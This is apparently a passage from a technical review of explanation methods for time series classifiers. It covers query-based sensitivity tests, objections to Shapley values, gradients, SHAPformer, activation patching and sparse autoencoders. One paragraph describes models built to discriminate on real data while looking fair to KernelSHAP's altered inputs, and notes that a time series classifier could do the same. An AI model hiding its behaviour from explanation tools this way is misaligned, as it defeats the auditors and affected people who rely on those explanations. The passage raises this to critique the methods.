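A user who wants to know how the classifier responds to height can change the height and query the classifier. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse this approach for models whose output changes by at most $L$ per unit of input. Suppose the output moves by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere within a range of width $\delta$. Around that point there is a stretch of width $2\varepsilon/L$ where the output still differs from its original value, unless the range ends first. The chance that at least one of $n$ random queries lands in this stretch is

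$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

If the output changes by 0.05 somewhere between heights 2 and 3, and by at most 0.5 per unit of height, a random query has a one in five chance of detecting a change. Ten queries have an 89% chance of detecting one. If the output does not depend on height in this range, the test never detects a change.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries detect a sensitivity of practical interest more than 90% of the time. Varying 150 time points independently would therefore take too many queries, but varying one named property, such as the height, width or timing of a QRS complex, takes few. Neves and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they shifted misclassified heartbeats in time.

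*Unveiling Signal Property Usage in Transformers for Time Series Classification* reports that transformer classifiers were particularly sensitive to sharp transitions on FordA and to frequency and trend on ECG5000. Training with smaller batches made the networks more responsive to fine local detail.

Direct tests have limits too. The altered series can be off-manifold, and the user has to think of the right property to test. These tests are still queries, so they cannot separate P from Q.

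### Are Shapley values a measure of importance?

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that Shapley values, both marginal and conditional, are flawed and generally unsuitable for measuring feature importance. They support their case against marginal values by citing Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate illegally on real data but behave differently on the altered inputs that KernelSHAP creates, so the explanations make the models look fair. Someone could build a time series classifier that does the same, because an altered series containing a flat segment with a jump at each end is easy to recognise.

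Another objection to both kinds of value concerns models that multiply their inputs. If the model outputs $x_1 x_2 x_3$ and the inputs are independent and average 0, the expected output is 0 whenever any input is missing. Each input therefore gets a third of the output. For inputs of 1, 1 and 10, each gets about 3.3, which Kumar and colleagues consider uninformative because the sizes of the inputs don't affect the shares. The equal shares are defensible, though, since the prediction needs all three inputs.

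Another objection is that a large positive Shapley value is a poor guide to changing the input. Take $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, with $x$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. The average output is 0 and the output at $x=1$ is 2, so the Shapley value is +2. A person who wanted a higher output might raise $x$, but the output is already at its maximum and would fall to 1 at $x=2$.

Kumar and colleagues also draw on research on how people explain events. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and choose the contrast that interests them. A Shapley value averages over many contrasts, and the baseline may be an average output that no real case produces.

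Merrick and Taly, whose work Kumar and colleagues discuss, offer a partial reply. If the replacements come from a chosen reference, the values explain why the model gave this output rather than the one it gives for the reference. Normal beats, for example, provide a clear contrast for explaining a heartbeat. Kumar and colleagues answer that each value still averages several contributions, so it does not give the effect of any single change. The running example supports them, since bump A has a value of 0.4 but putting it back adds either 0.8 or nothing.

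*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extend this objection using a strict definition of relevance, under which an input is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs that guarantees the prediction. The first paper shows that relevant inputs can get a Shapley value of 0, and the second proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables.

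In a variant of the two-bump example, the series has bump A but not B, and each bump appears in half of the background set, independently of the other. Bump A alone guarantees an output of 0.9, so the absence of B is irrelevant by this definition. Yet the Shapley values are +0.3 for A and −0.1 for the missing B. The −0.1 is still informative, because the absence of B lowers the expected output when it is unknown whether A is present. But Shapley values measure something different from this definition of relevance, so they are unsuitable for finding what guarantees the prediction.

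Kumar and colleagues accept that Shapley values may help guide an investigation, and that they have a clear interpretation in some narrow settings. For time series, this suggests using an attribution map to choose which segments to test directly.

### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one input value changes slightly. Software can compute it for every value of a series in one backward pass through the network, whereas KernelSHAP needs hundreds or thousands of queries. The gradient also shows whether the output rises or falls as the height increases from 2, which the attributions in the height table could not show, since the slope there is positive in some rows and negative in others. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably detects sensitivity to a small enough change.

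The gradient is unreliable for larger changes. When either bump alone is enough for a confident prediction, the softmax is saturated and the gradient for both bumps is close to 0. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input. However, the resulting attributions are complete, so the impossibility theorem applies to them.

Computing gradients requires access to the network, but the gradients depend only on the input-output function. Two networks with the same outputs everywhere have the same gradients, so integrated gradients cannot distinguish their mechanisms any better than KernelSHAP can. In the small linear models of *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods*, integrated gradients gave almost the same scores as KernelSHAP, and both methods credited a term that is always zero on real data.

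### Shapley values computed inside a transformer

Internal access can also remove the need for replacements. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* presents SHAPformer, a forecasting model that hides inputs by changing its attention weights. A transformer turns attention scores $a_i$ into weights

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

Setting an attention score to minus infinity makes its weight 0, so nothing from that input reaches later layers. During training, SHAPformer hides each input day and each additional variable half the time, so it learns to forecast from any subset of them.

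On electricity data with 13 groups of inputs, SHAPformer can evaluate all 8,192 subsets of the groups and compute exact Shapley values in 0.6 seconds. For an ordinary transformer, the standard sampling method took 484 seconds to approximate the values, and a version with grouped inputs took 3.5 seconds. SHAPformer's forecast error was about 1% higher than the ordinary transformer's, and training took about 13 times as long. Each additional group also doubles the number of subsets. On synthetic data, with 14 groups and a larger model, an explanation took 22 seconds, compared with 8 for grouped sampling.

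SHAPformer solves the problem of unrealistic splices only for models trained in this way. It cannot explain a network that is already in use, and its explanations may not carry over to one. On the real data, SHAPformer relied most on past load, while the explanations of the ordinary transformer gave more weight to the hour and the day of the week.

The paper describes SHAPformer's explanations as true to both the model and the data. This is reasonable for SHAPformer itself, because it learned to forecast with inputs missing. But a model trained to forecast well from incomplete inputs will infer the missing ones from correlated inputs. Its Shapley values therefore resemble conditional Shapley values and share their weakness as a debugging tool.

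In *Unifying Prediction and Explanation in Time-Series Transformers via Shapley-based Pretraining*, Cheng, Xing and colleagues (2025) add a second output to a transformer and train it to estimate Shapley values alongside the prediction. On four classification datasets, this method was three to five times as fast as TimeSHAP, with similar faithfulness scores. The values are only estimates, and a final correction spreads any error in their sum equally over all cells, so the sum is right even if individual values are wrong.

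Both methods use the network's internals to produce attributions for its inputs. Neither describes the steps in between.

### Intervening on the network's parts

*Mechanistic interpretability* studies those steps by examining and altering a network's internal activity, which could distinguish P from Q. For a flat series, switching on P's filter at A raises the output to 0.9, whereas Q's filter at A must be switched off to get the same result.

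In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification* (2025), Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues applied the approach to a transformer that recognises which of nine speakers pronounced a Japanese vowel. Each recording has 12 channels and up to 25 time steps. The transformer was 97.6% accurate. Each of its three layers runs eight attention calculations, called heads, in parallel.

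Their main method is activation patching. They ran the network on a recording it classified correctly and saved its internal activity. They then ran it on a misclassified recording of the same speaker, overwrote part of the activity with the saved values, and measured how much the probability of the correct class rose. They did this for two pairs of recordings.

| Part overwritten | Rise, first pair | Rise, second pair |
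|---|---|---|
| All heads in layer 1 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| All heads in layer 2 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| All heads in layer 3 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Best single head in layer 1 | 0.68 | 0.19 |

Kalnāre and colleagues conclude that the first layer has the strongest causal influence. But overwriting an early layer also changes what every later layer receives, so a large effect there is not surprising. The best single head was different in each pair, so the results only weakly support the idea that the network uses a fixed circuit for all recordings.

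Dividing credit among internal parts also raises the same problem as dividing it among segments. In the first pair, overwriting each first-layer head separately produced rises in probability that add up to 3.40, but overwriting all of them together raised it by only 0.89. When Kalnāre and colleagues overwrote single time steps within heads, starting with the most influential, the sixth change lowered the probability from 0.54 to 0.48. Patching can also combine internal activity that would never occur together in a normal run, much as splicing creates off-manifold series.

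Kalnāre and colleagues also trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that represents internal activity as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature responded most strongly to recordings of a single speaker in which three channels peaked while another dipped. They did not alter this feature to see whether the classification depended on it. They acknowledge that the work is labour-intensive, covers only attention heads, and may not generalise to other datasets.

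In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested a sparse autoencoder on a larger scale. Their method learns 1,280 features from a network's internal activity, each tied to a few clinical variables and up to four time periods. Another trained component then selects the features that matter for a given patient. They applied the method to five networks that predict outcomes such as death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive-care data.

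To test faithfulness, Yeo and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked measurements with the patient's nearest values in time and recorded how much the prediction changed. On four of the networks, their method scored between 0.043 and 0.097, compared with 0.031 to 0.060 for integrated gradients and 0.009 to 0.016 for TimeSHAP. On the fifth network, STraTS, it scored 0.016, while integrated gradients scored 0.067 and TimeSHAP 0.029. They attribute the low score to how STraTS mixes information from different variables, so that the autoencoder cannot trace a feature back to particular variables.

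A language model wrote labels for the method's features from example patients, and four clinicians gave a sample of 30 labels average ratings of 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5 for plausibility. Much of the method's advantage in written explanations came from these labels, and without them its features no longer clearly beat ordinary attributions. The features were also only partly reproducible, since matching features shared 77% of their variables when Yeo and colleagues retrained the method.

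*Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) found that in a large pretrained forecasting model, the middle-layer features, which respond to sudden changes, mattered most for predictions. Features in the final layer were redundant or even harmful. In the same study, an automatic procedure could label only 17.2% of the features, so most still have no description.

*Interpretability for Time Series Transformers using A Concept Bottleneck Framework* (2024) trains chosen components of a forecasting transformer to resemble predefined concepts, instead of searching for meaningful components after training. Accuracy stayed about the same on six datasets, and users could adjust a component when the data shifted over time. The paper tested only one architecture, and the approach requires training a new model.

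### When queries are the better choice

Many users cannot inspect a model's internals. A hospital, for example, may have access to a supplier's classifier only through an interface that returns class probabilities, so it cannot use gradients, patching or sparse autoencoders. It can still use LIME and KernelSHAP, which also work on non-neural classifiers such as HIVE-COTE.

Queries also allow comparisons between models. A team choosing between InceptionTime, a transformer and HIVE-COTE can use the same segments, masks and replacements for each, so any difference between the attribution maps beyond sampling error comes from the models' outputs. An attention head in the transformer has no counterpart in the other two. Methods that use a model's internals may not even transfer between transformers, as the results on STraTS show.

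Queries can also test claims based on a network's internals. If a sparse autoencoder suggests that a classifier relies on a peak in three channels, flattening that peak should change the output. If the output stays the same for many such recordings, either the claim is wrong or other evidence in the recordings is enough to produce the same output. Removing that evidence as well can show which explanation is right.
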